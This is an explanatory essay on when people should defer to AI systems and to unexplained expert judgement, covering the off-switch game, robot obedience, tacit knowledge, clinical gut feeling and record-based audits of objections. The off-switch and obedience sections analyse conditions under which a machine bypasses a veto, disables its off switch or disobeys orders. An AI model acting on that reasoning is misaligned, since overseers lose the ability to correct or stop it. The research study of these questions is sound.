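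In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when it was much more accurate than they were. In the patch example, suppose the reviewer defers to the AI so often that, where the two disagree, the team keeps 14 of the AI's 15 correct judgements but only one of the reviewer's ten. The team is then right on 80 patches, no better than the AI alone. In the case studies, synergy was still possible despite some over-reliance if the person's and the AI's errors were different enough.

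### Does a better track record oblige deference?

Philosophers have long asked how far people should defer to experts. One view, called preemptionism, is that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines whether the same applies to an AI system that is more reliable than its user.

The case for preemption, in which the AI's judgement replaces the supervisor's, rests on the AI's track record. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a supervisor on 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of questions, and the AI is right in 79% of those disagreements. Unless the supervisor can tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong, siding with the supervisor in some of them lowers accuracy.

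Lange argues that preemption goes too far. The AI may have missed something the user knows, but its success can lead users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. If it develops a systematic fault, people who have stopped using their own judgement may not notice. When an AI gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who sets aside their own reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it.

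He proposes instead that users should weigh the AI's output as part of their total evidence. Under his account, they should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has been validated
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider

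The last condition also guards against double counting, because it requires evidence that the AI lacked. How strong that evidence must be depends on the track record. In the example above, the odds in a disagreement are 27 to 7 in the AI's favour, so the new evidence must be nearly four times as likely if the supervisor is right as if the AI is right. Suppose the supervisor knows that a customer uses an old version of a program, which the AI could not have known, and this fact is ten times as likely if the supervisor is right. The odds are then 70 to 27 in the supervisor's favour, a 72% chance that the supervisor is right, so the supervisor should override the AI.

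In most cases, then, the total-evidence account and preemptionism recommend the same decision. They differ on whether the supervisor should keep forming a judgement that could reveal an exception. A defender of preemption can reply that people see exceptions too often. An organisation can test this by recording how often overrides turn out to be right. If supervisors are right in fewer than half of their overrides on yes-or-no questions, they would do better to follow the AI in those cases. Evidence that a supervisor can't put into words is harder to assess in this way.

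### The off-switch game

So far, the person or organisation has decided who has authority, but a machine that acts independently may be able to prevent a supervisor from intervening. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine designed to benefit a person would have a reason to allow intervention.

A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person approve or veto it. Switching off is worth 0. If the person judges perfectly, they approve the action exactly when *U* is at least 0, so proposing it is worth the average of max(*U*, 0).

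Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3:

$$\text{act at once: } 0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$$
$$\text{let a perfect overseer decide: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

The robot gains 6 by leaving the decision to the overseer, who blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives if the overseer is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the outcome could be good or bad.

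If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, proposing it is worth

$$0.7(1-\varepsilon) \times 10 - 0.3\,\varepsilon \times 20 = 7 - 13\varepsilon$$

This is more than 1 when ε is below 6/13, or about 46%. The robot should therefore accept the decision of an overseer who is only slightly better than a coin toss, because although the robot is quite likely to be right, it has much to lose if it is wrong.

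Overconfidence reduces this tolerance for the overseer's errors, so a robot may bypass an overseer whose judgement would have improved the outcome. If the robot believes that the action is good with probability 0.95, it expects 8.5 from acting at once and 9.5 − 10.5ε from proposing it, where ε is the overseer's error rate. It would then accept a veto only from an overseer who errs less than 9.5% of the time. Suppose the real probability is still 0.7 and the overseer errs 20% of the time. The robot acts at once and gets 1 on average, although the overseer's decision would have been worth 4.4.

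The result also depends on what the robot assumes about the overseer. If it treats a veto as a random event, it can't learn anything from one. In the researchers' example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's goal is clear and the child can't judge its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold.

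Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* how fragile the result can be. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

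Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If the assistant could learn Alice's answer and still choose freely, learning it would never make the assistant worse off. But if the assistant is confident enough, it will make the booking regardless of her answer. The original aim was to make machines safe without specifying human preferences correctly. Neth objects that the outcome now depends on the machine's starting beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard to get right.

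The information available to each party also affects whether a machine defers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did, that a machine that can learn the person's preferences from another source may do better by disabling its off switch, learning, and only then deciding. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) examines a version of the game where the two parties know different things. It found that allowing limited communication can make the machine defer less, even though such communication never lowers the value the two can jointly achieve.

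### Obedience to fallible people

In the off-switch game, the person only approves or vetoes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot can obey each order literally, or infer what the person wants from all the orders so far and act on that. For example, a self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast for the snow, but not when a child accidentally switches on manual driving.

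Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The best robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's own decisions, so the more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying. The robot also learns more slowly from a person who makes more mistakes, because their orders are less informative.

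In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model of a person's preferences left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving robots models that include too many considerations rather than too few.

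They also propose a check that the robot can run before it disobeys anyone. The robot obeys a first set of orders, ten in their simulations, and works out for each one whether it would have followed that order if it had come first. With their inference method, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always follow a first order. If the robot finds that it often would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the check avoided much of the harm from an incomplete model without reducing the benefit of a good one.

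They advise that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now. The review rule supports the same caution, because a machine that overrides its supervisor relies on its own estimates of *p* and *h*. An organisation can check both estimates against audited cases before it gives the machine the authority to override.

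## Judgement that supervisors cannot explain

A supervisor may object to an AI system's work without being able to explain why. For example, an engineer might read a coding agent's plan for moving a customer database, find no mistake in it, and still not want to approve it. The organisation then has to decide whether that reluctance is evidence of a problem with the plan.

### Tacit cues and their lookalikes

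A tacit cue is something a person responds to when judging but cannot put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's summary of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi noted, for example, that people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but usually can't say how.

The engineer's reluctance might come from a tacit cue or from something else:

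| Source | Example | What the engineer says when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit cue | The plan resembles earlier migrations that failed | "I don't know", even after careful questioning |
| Cue nobody has asked about | The plan has no step for restoring the old data | Names the missing step |
| Misreported cue | The agent's report is unusually short | Blames the missing step |
| Mere bias | The plan uses a programming language the engineer dislikes | May name it, deny it or not know |

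If a supervisor still can't describe a cue after questioning, the cue is probably tacit rather than one that nobody had asked about, though a better interviewer might still draw it out. Questioning can't rule out bias, which shifts a person's judgement for reasons unrelated to the outcome. To someone who can't name the bias, it may feel just like a useful tacit cue. Detecting it requires comparing the person's judgements with outcomes.

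### Wrong accounts of one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes did not notice what had influenced them, their own response to it, or the connection between the two.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one of the experiments. Passers-by compared items of clothing laid out in a row, in random order, and chose the right-most item far more often than chance would predict. When asked why, they gave other reasons. Nobody mentioned the item's position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

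Researchers dispute how far this result extends. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment does not show that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy, because the usual interpretations are wrong about what people could introspect on. A shopper may know that one item seemed best without knowing why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the original paper's legacy mixed because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental programme had continued its work.

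Even the narrower reading matters for supervision. If an organisation requires a reason for every objection, the engineer may sincerely cite the missing restore step when the short report actually prompted the objection. Once the agent adds the step, the engineer has no stated objection left, and whatever the report left out remains undiscovered.

### Nurses and fire commanders

Some of the best-known evidence for trusting unexplained judgement comes from neonatal intensive care. In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests were positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the nurses could not at first describe how they did it. The researchers then asked them about specific incidents, using a semi-structured interview method called cognitive task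 analysis, and identified a range of cues and patterns. Some of these were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Further research confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and produced a training programme.

Nobody had therefore asked about at least some of the nurses' cues in the right way. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) suggests why these cues might be hard to describe. In a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of affected babies, early changes may mean little separately but point to a problem when they occur together, so a nurse might not be able to name a single decisive sign.

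Interviews about remembered incidents can't show how often nurses worry about patients who turn out to be fine. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) recorded nurses' worries as they arose. Nurses on four adult wards rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, over 31,159 patient-shifts. The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 77% of them. The confirmation rate was 68% for nurses with less than a year of experience and 79% for the others.

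The scores also predicted transfers to intensive care. The risk rose from a baseline of 0.15% per patient-day to 5.8% after the highest worry score, a 38-fold increase, although most patients with that score were not transferred. AUROC was 0.92 with the scores grouped into three levels. Some of this accuracy may reflect the nurses' own actions, because they nearly always called a clinician when their worry rose, and that call could lead to a transfer. The study also could not separate intuition from deliberate analysis of things like vital signs.

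A systematic review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found 37 signs behind nurses' worry and grouped them into ten indicators, including changes in breathing and agitation. One indicator was "knowing without a rationale", so some of the worry remained unexplained. *The Golden Rule Nurse Generated Data* (2026) cites evidence that signs of concern in nurses' behaviour predict deterioration up to 48 hours before physiological indicators change.

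The psychologist Gary Klein explains judgements like these as recognition. He and his colleagues studied fire commanders and found that they usually considered only one option before acting, not two as the team had expected. Experience brought a plausible action to mind, and the commanders imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they modified the action or moved on to the next most plausible one. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a nurse can recognise a sick baby without being able to list the features, much as a child can recognise a dog.

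### Formulas that outperform experts

The case against relying on expert intuition began with the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies comparing human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

Grove and colleagues (2000) later analysed 136 such comparisons, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein give the results:

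| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No difference | 65 | 48% |
| Human judgement more accurate | 8 | 6% |

A formula fitted to a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. In Goldberg (1970), 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the 11 test scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on.

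The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent, and may judge the same case differently on different days. To see how this works, split a clinician's ratings into the part that the formula reproduces and the remainder. Let *R* be the correlation between the formula and the clinician, *m* the correlation between the formula and the true outcome, and *c* the correlation between the remainder and the outcome. Then

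$$\text{clinician's correlation with the outcome} = Rm + \sqrt{1-R^2}\,c$$

Suppose *R* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.35. If the remainder is pure noise, *c* is 0 and the clinician's correlation with the outcome is 0.28, lower than the formula's 0.35. But the remainder would also contain any useful tacit cue that the formula missed. The clinician would do better than the formula if *c* were above about 0.12.

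Goldberg's result suggests that when the clinicians departed from a consistent weighting of the scales, they mostly added noise. But they worked from test profiles, so the experiment provides little evidence about cues they might have noticed when meeting a patient.

Kahneman and Klein also caution against concluding that experts are inept. Most of the tasks that Grove and colleagues reviewed were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too. Formulas do better when the available cues are weak, because statistics can detect weak patterns and a formula applies them consistently. They can also do better in highly predictable settings, where people fail mainly through lapses of attention.

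### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, which are too rare to have affected the data behind it, so anyone who knows about the injury should predict that the professor will stay at home.

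Giving experts a veto for such cases can make the results worse, because experts may see broken legs where there are none. Suppose the formula makes 1,000 predictions and gets 900 right, and ten of its errors involve a real broken leg. Someone who overrides only those ten raises the total to 910. If the same person also overrides 40 other predictions that seem exceptional, and the formula was right about 36 of them, the total falls to 878. That is 22 fewer than the formula got right alone, even though the person caught every real broken leg.

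A broken leg is also unusually good evidence. Other people can verify it, its effect on the outcome is nearly certain, and the formula clearly did not take it into account. An engineer has evidence of this kind if she knows that the customer's database is running an unsupported version. If she only feels uneasy, she may be responding to something just as important, but nobody else can check what it is or whether the agent has already considered it.

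### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein studied its successes. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for skilled intuition:

- **Regular surroundings.** There must be stable relationships between cues that someone could identify, at least in principle, and later events.
- **A chance to learn them.** People need prolonged practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

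Kahneman and Klein call an environment "high-validity" if it gives dependable signs of what is likely to happen next. Firefighting and medicine have fairly high validity, because a building is likely to show signs before it collapses and a baby before it becomes seriously ill. Validity is almost zero for long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices. A high-validity environment can still involve uncertainty. A good poker player can lose a hand, for example, but still learns which bets are favourable.

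People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

A person's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how they would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Expertise also varies by task within one profession. Auditors may be skilled at working with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud.

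### Watching an agent whose model keeps changing

A nurse's experience accumulates because the signs of infection in babies change little from year to year. Someone who supervises an AI agent may get a new model every few months, and how much of their intuition remains useful depends on which signs it relies on.

Some cues come from the work itself. A change to code that many other programs depend on is risky whichever model wrote it, so an engineer's feel for such changes should still apply when the model changes. Other cues come from a model's tendencies, which an update can reverse. In the tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its work, but Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own. A supervisor who had learned to mark down the older model's self-assessments would have adjusted the newer model's in the wrong direction.

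Frequent model updates also limit how much practice supervisors get. Suppose an engineer reviews 20 patches a day and the model changes after 60 working days. If one patch in 400 has a particular dangerous fault, the engineer will see only about three examples among 1,200 patches, and may not learn of those faults before the update. Automated tests give faster feedback, but from it the engineer mainly learns to predict which patches will pass the tests.

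The supervisor's own actions can distort the feedback, as the physician's did. An engineer who checks only the patches that feel wrong won't find faults in the others. This is a selective labels problem, and it will make the engineer's hunches seem accurate whether or not they are. Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which would reduce how much a supervisor learns from watching.

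A formula would have the same problem with updates as the engineer's intuition, because formulas also become obsolete when conditions change. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) proposes that organisations record experts' weak signals over long periods and have the experts help validate what an AI system infers from them. The proposal is not based on experiments. For agents, the record would at least have to include which model each signal concerned.

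### What written criteria leave out

An organisation could try to depend less on unexplained judgement by writing down what its reviewers look for. Spangher and colleagues measured how much such criteria miss in 42 prediction tasks across seven fields, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements. The judgements came from real decisions, such as whether a software project accepted a patch, whether a conference accepted a paper, or how many votes a story received. For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the decision:

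- **Programs** check a text automatically, for example by testing whether a patch breaks anything that used to work.
- **Programs and written criteria** add questions that a language model answers about the text, such as whether a patch's description explains what changed and why.
- **The full model** is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts and the recorded decisions. It can also use the scores from the programs and criteria.

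The researchers then calculated how much of the full model's advantage over chance the programs and criteria could match:

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{programs and criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{full model}} - 0.5}$$

For votes on short stories, the AUROCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share was 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The researchers also tried to remove the influence of features unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting, which could have inflated the full model's score.

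The written criteria might fall short only because the researchers had missed some. To estimate the value of undiscovered criteria, they used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Language models proposed criteria in rounds. If *G* is the gain in AUROC from the newly found criteria and μ is the share of the last round's proposals that had never come up before, then

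$$\text{value still undiscovered} \le G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For example, if the new criteria added 0.02 and 60% of the last proposals were new, the criteria still missing would add at most 0.02 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.03. This limit assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The paper's main text reports that the limit held in all 30 tests on earlier rounds, but an appendix shows that it failed on one news task, where later rounds added 0.018 despite a limit of 0.007.

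In four tasks, including predicting the BBC's most-read articles, undiscovered criteria could explain the whole gap. That is much less plausible for the story votes, where a single missing criterion would have to contribute at least 22 times as much as the best round of discoveries. Better instructions for applying the criteria raised AUROC by at most 0.05, and using a better language model to apply them raised it by at most 0.031, compared with a gap of 0.127 for the story votes.

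The articulated share varied by field:

| Field | Articulated share |
|---|---|
| Software | At least 85% overall, 72% to 92% by task |
| Mathematics | At least 85% overall, 74% to 92% by task |
| Law and journalism | At least 85% overall |
| Humour | About 85% for votes on jokes |
| Creative writing and peer review | About 61% to 66% |

The gap tended to be wider when more people took part in a decision. In peer review, the criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. Software collected or generated these criteria. No expert wrote any for the study, and an expert's list might capture more.

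Spangher and colleagues also tested what happens when a system selects texts by stated criteria alone. For each writing prompt or question, the criteria-based model and the full model ranked the same pool of responses, most of them written by language models. The full model's top-ranked response came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, but the criteria-based model's top-ranked response reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Selecting by the stated criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than selecting by the full model lost of the stated criteria. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model chose a scene with top marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice, while the full model chose a story with the opposite scores.

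Nobody recorded human preferences for these pools, so the comparison shows only how the two models differ. On human-written texts, where the researchers knew what people had chosen, the full model did better. When the two models picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. The researchers did not test whether training a model on the stated criteria would cause the same loss.

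They also stress that they have not proved the gap to be tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, but what remains is whatever the full model learned that the criteria did not capture. The gap describes the combined choices of many people, each of whom might have been able to explain their own.

Predicting what people prefer is also different from predicting what is correct. For mathematics answers, automated correctness checks barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept (AUROC of 0.55 or less), while written criteria such as brevity and clarity predicted it better (0.65 to 0.66). A reviewer's unexplained dislike of a patch could come from a real fault or from a taste that other reviewers share. Finding out which requires checking that reviewer's objections against outcomes.

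## How much weight to give an unexplained objection

An automated crane is about to lift a load. Its control system estimates a 95% chance that the lift will go acceptably, based on the load's weight, the wind speed and camera images. An operator with twenty years' experience watches the load settle in its straps and says something is wrong, but can't say what. The site manager has to decide whether to go ahead.

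### The argument for deferring

The argument for letting the operator's judgement decide has four premises:

1. The operator is responding to information that the system lacks.
2. That information bears on whether the lift will fail.
3. The operator's failure to explain the information doesn't show that it is absent.
4. Stopping costs less than a failed lift.

The manager should therefore stop the lift.

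A critic of the first premise can say that the operator may be reacting to a gust that the wind sensor has also measured. The 95% would then already reflect the gust, so the manager would be counting the same evidence twice. The reply is that people close to the work often notice things first. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* reports that nurses frequently described worry before patients' vital signs changed, although all the evidence was retrospective. A manager can test whether this operator also notices problems before the sensor does.

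The evidence is less favorable to the second premise. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. But the other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events.

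*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, describes a related test. Researchers added details from case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, to a model that predicted judges' decisions. Its predictions improved for judges who outperformed the algorithm and worsened for those who did not. These results count against deferring to experienced people in general, but are consistent with deferring to an operator whose past objections have usually been right.

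A critic of the third premise can say that experts can usually name a real fault, so failing to name one is evidence that there is none. This is a reason to give an unexplained objection less weight than an explained one, but not to ignore it, because operators cannot always explain a sound objection. The neonatal nurses whom Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed, for example, could not at first describe cues that later research confirmed.

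Even if the fourth premise is true, stopping may not be justified. Suppose a failed lift costs $20,000 and postponing costs $3,000. At a 5% chance of failure, going ahead costs only $1,000 on average. Postponing is worthwhile only if that chance is above 3,000/20,000, or 15%. A defender of the argument can reply that the objection itself raises the chance of failure, and that the manager may have a cheaper option than postponing. The decision then depends on how much the objection raises that chance, which isn't stated in any of the four premises.

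### Setting the weight from a record

The manager can estimate this from past lifts without knowing any of the operator's reasons. Suppose the operator objected to 60% of the lifts that failed and 10% of those that succeeded. The odds of failure after an objection are

$$\frac{P(\text{fail})}{P(\text{succeed})} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{fail})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{succeed})} = \frac{5}{95} \times \frac{0.60}{0.10} = \frac{6}{19}$$

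If 5% of lifts would fail, then 50 in 1,000 would fail and 950 would succeed. An operator who objects to 60% of the lifts that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed would object to 30 of the 50 and 95 of the 950. Of these 125 objections, 30 are right, so an objection raises the chance of failure from 5% to 24%. The same result comes from multiplying the initial odds of failure, 1 to 19, by the likelihood ratio, which is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. This gives odds of 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6/25.

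Most of the operator's objections are therefore false alarms, but the 24% failure rate is above the 15% threshold, so the manager should postpone. The operator's silence is also informative, since only 20 of the 875 lifts without an objection fail, or 2.3%.

The record can also show how much a missing explanation matters. Suppose the operator can explain half of the 30 correct objections but only a fifth of the 95 false alarms. That leaves 15 correct objections and 76 false alarms unexplained. The chance of failure is then 15/91 (16%) after an unexplained objection and 15/34 (44%) after an explained one. In this example, an unexplained objection deserves considerably less weight than an explained one, but it still justifies postponing.

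### Removing what the system already knows

The 60% and 10% must come from lifts that the system rated at about 95%. Otherwise, the operator may get credit for noticing dangers that the system had also detected. Suppose the manager calculated those rates from the following 1,200 lifts:

| System's estimate | Failed lifts with an objection | Successful lifts with an objection | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
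| 95% | 8 of 50 (16%) | 76 of 950 (8%) | 2.0 |
| 25% | 112 of 150 (75%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 1.6 |
| All lifts | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 6.0 |

The operator looks very perceptive overall, mainly because they often object to lifts that the system also rates poorly. Among lifts the system rates at 95%, an objection only doubles the odds of failure, from 5/95 to 10/95. The chance of failure is then 9.5% rather than 24%, so postponing the lift isn't justified.

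In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) studied 8,377 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. They asked clinicians to record whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong with each child. The clinicians recorded this feeling for 20% of the children. Of these, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others, so the odds of admission were 2.47 times as high. After the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to admission, such as wheezing and the child's age, the ratio fell to 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89).

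Most of the feeling's predictive value therefore seems to have come from signs the clinicians had already recorded. But only 78 children were admitted, so the study can't rule out a modest independent effect. The clinicians also seem to have used "gut feeling" broadly, often for children who were visibly ill.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied a narrower kind of feeling, a sense that something was wrong even though the clinical assessment was that the illness was not severe. Six of the 3,369 children with that assessment were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, acting on the feeling could have caught two of those six, with 44 false alarms. The likelihood ratio is about 25, but it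 rests on only two children. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that the feeling had limited value for predicting serious bacterial infections, especially when it came from junior doctors.

### Matching cases and swapping judgements

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. Let *X* be the algorithm's inputs, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. The test tries to reject the hypothesis that, once we know *X*, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome:

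$$H_0:\; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors in the real record.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then count the errors again. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of these shuffled records in which the predictions did at least as well as the real ones. A very small share is evidence that the expert has extra information.

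Suppose two patients look identical to an algorithm. A doctor admits the first and sends the second home, and only the first turns out to need urgent treatment. Both decisions were correct, but swapping them would produce two errors. Since the algorithm's inputs were the same for both patients, they can't explain how the doctor told them apart. If the doctor makes the same decision for both patients, or both have the same outcome, swapping the decisions doesn't change the number of errors.

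Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine items, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% had an outcome that justified admission, and 55% of the doctors' decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, but it would have missed 2% of the patients who needed care, while the doctors missed 1%.

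The doctors appear to have used extra information, although a hospital that looked only at accuracy might conclude that they added nothing. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each of 1,808 matched pairs increased the number of errors in 66 pairs and reduced it in only 4. Without extra information, increases and reductions should have been about equally common. Some of the pairs were not exact matches, but the result was similar (42 against 2) among the 1,000 closest pairs, which were all identical on the nine items.

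The doctors were less accurate than the score because they admitted too many people, but they could tell some identical-looking patients apart. The information they used may not have been tacit. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

The test also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. If admission itself led to more urgent procedures, the doctors would seem better informed than they were. The hospitals reduced this problem by having a different specialist decide on urgent treatment, and the researchers also counted patients who were sent home and readmitted within 30 days.

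An AI system that reads thousands of pages of records may never see two identical cases, but the test still works if *X* is the system's estimate. The site manager could pair lifts that the system rated equally and see whether the operator had objected to the ones that failed. This would show whether the objections add information to the estimate, but not whether a better algorithm could extract the same information from the sensors.

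### Finding where the expert adds information

The emergency study showed that the doctors had extra information on average, but not for which patients. Even with only nine items, 2,893 of the patients formed 669 groups of identical cases, most with just a handful of people. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore used larger groups of cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. For a class *F* of algorithms, a group *S* qualifies if

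$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in F$$

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Within each group, the method then fits a line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. If the judgement has no linear relation to the outcome in that group, the line is flat and the judgement does not affect the prediction.

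Alur and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this prediction is lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α. Suppose half the cases in a group fail, no algorithm can tell the failures from the successes (so α = 0), and an expert objects to 70% of the failures and 30% of the successes. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the improvement is at least 0.04. Predicting a 70% chance of failure after an objection and 30% otherwise achieves this, with a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the best algorithm.

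They tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms and three radiologists to detect a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But there were 148 X-rays (29.6%) that all eight algorithms labelled as positive, and the radiologists could partly divide these:

| Within the 148 X-rays | Collapsed lungs correctly identified | Healthy lungs correctly identified |
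|---|---|---|
| All eight algorithms | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

These percentages imply that 106 of the X-rays showed a collapse and 42 did not. Replacing the algorithms' verdicts with the first radiologist's would have corrected 18 errors and added 17, so accuracy would hardly have changed. The verdicts are more useful as evidence, because when this radiologist saw no collapse, the chance of one fell from 72% to 49%, which might justify another scan. The correct answers were those given by a majority of five other radiologists, so any mistakes that radiologists tend to share would have made the verdicts look more accurate.

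In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the emergency patients. Using simple decision trees as the class of algorithms, they reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. A hospital could then decide for each group whether to ask for a doctor's judgement or rely on the score.

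### Veto, trigger or input

Once a manager has estimated how informative the objections are, they can use them in three ways. An objection can act as a veto that postpones the lift, trigger an inspection, or serve as an input that changes the system's estimate.

Suppose an inspection costs $1,200, and the manager postpones the lift only if it finds a fault. For 1,000 lifts rated at 95%, the total costs would be:

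| Response to an objection | Likelihood ratio 6 (60% and 10%) | Likelihood ratio 2 (16% and 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Veto | $775,000 | $1,092,000 |
| Trigger, inspection finds every fault | $640,000 | $965,000 |
| Trigger, inspection finds half the faults | $895,000 | $1,033,000 |

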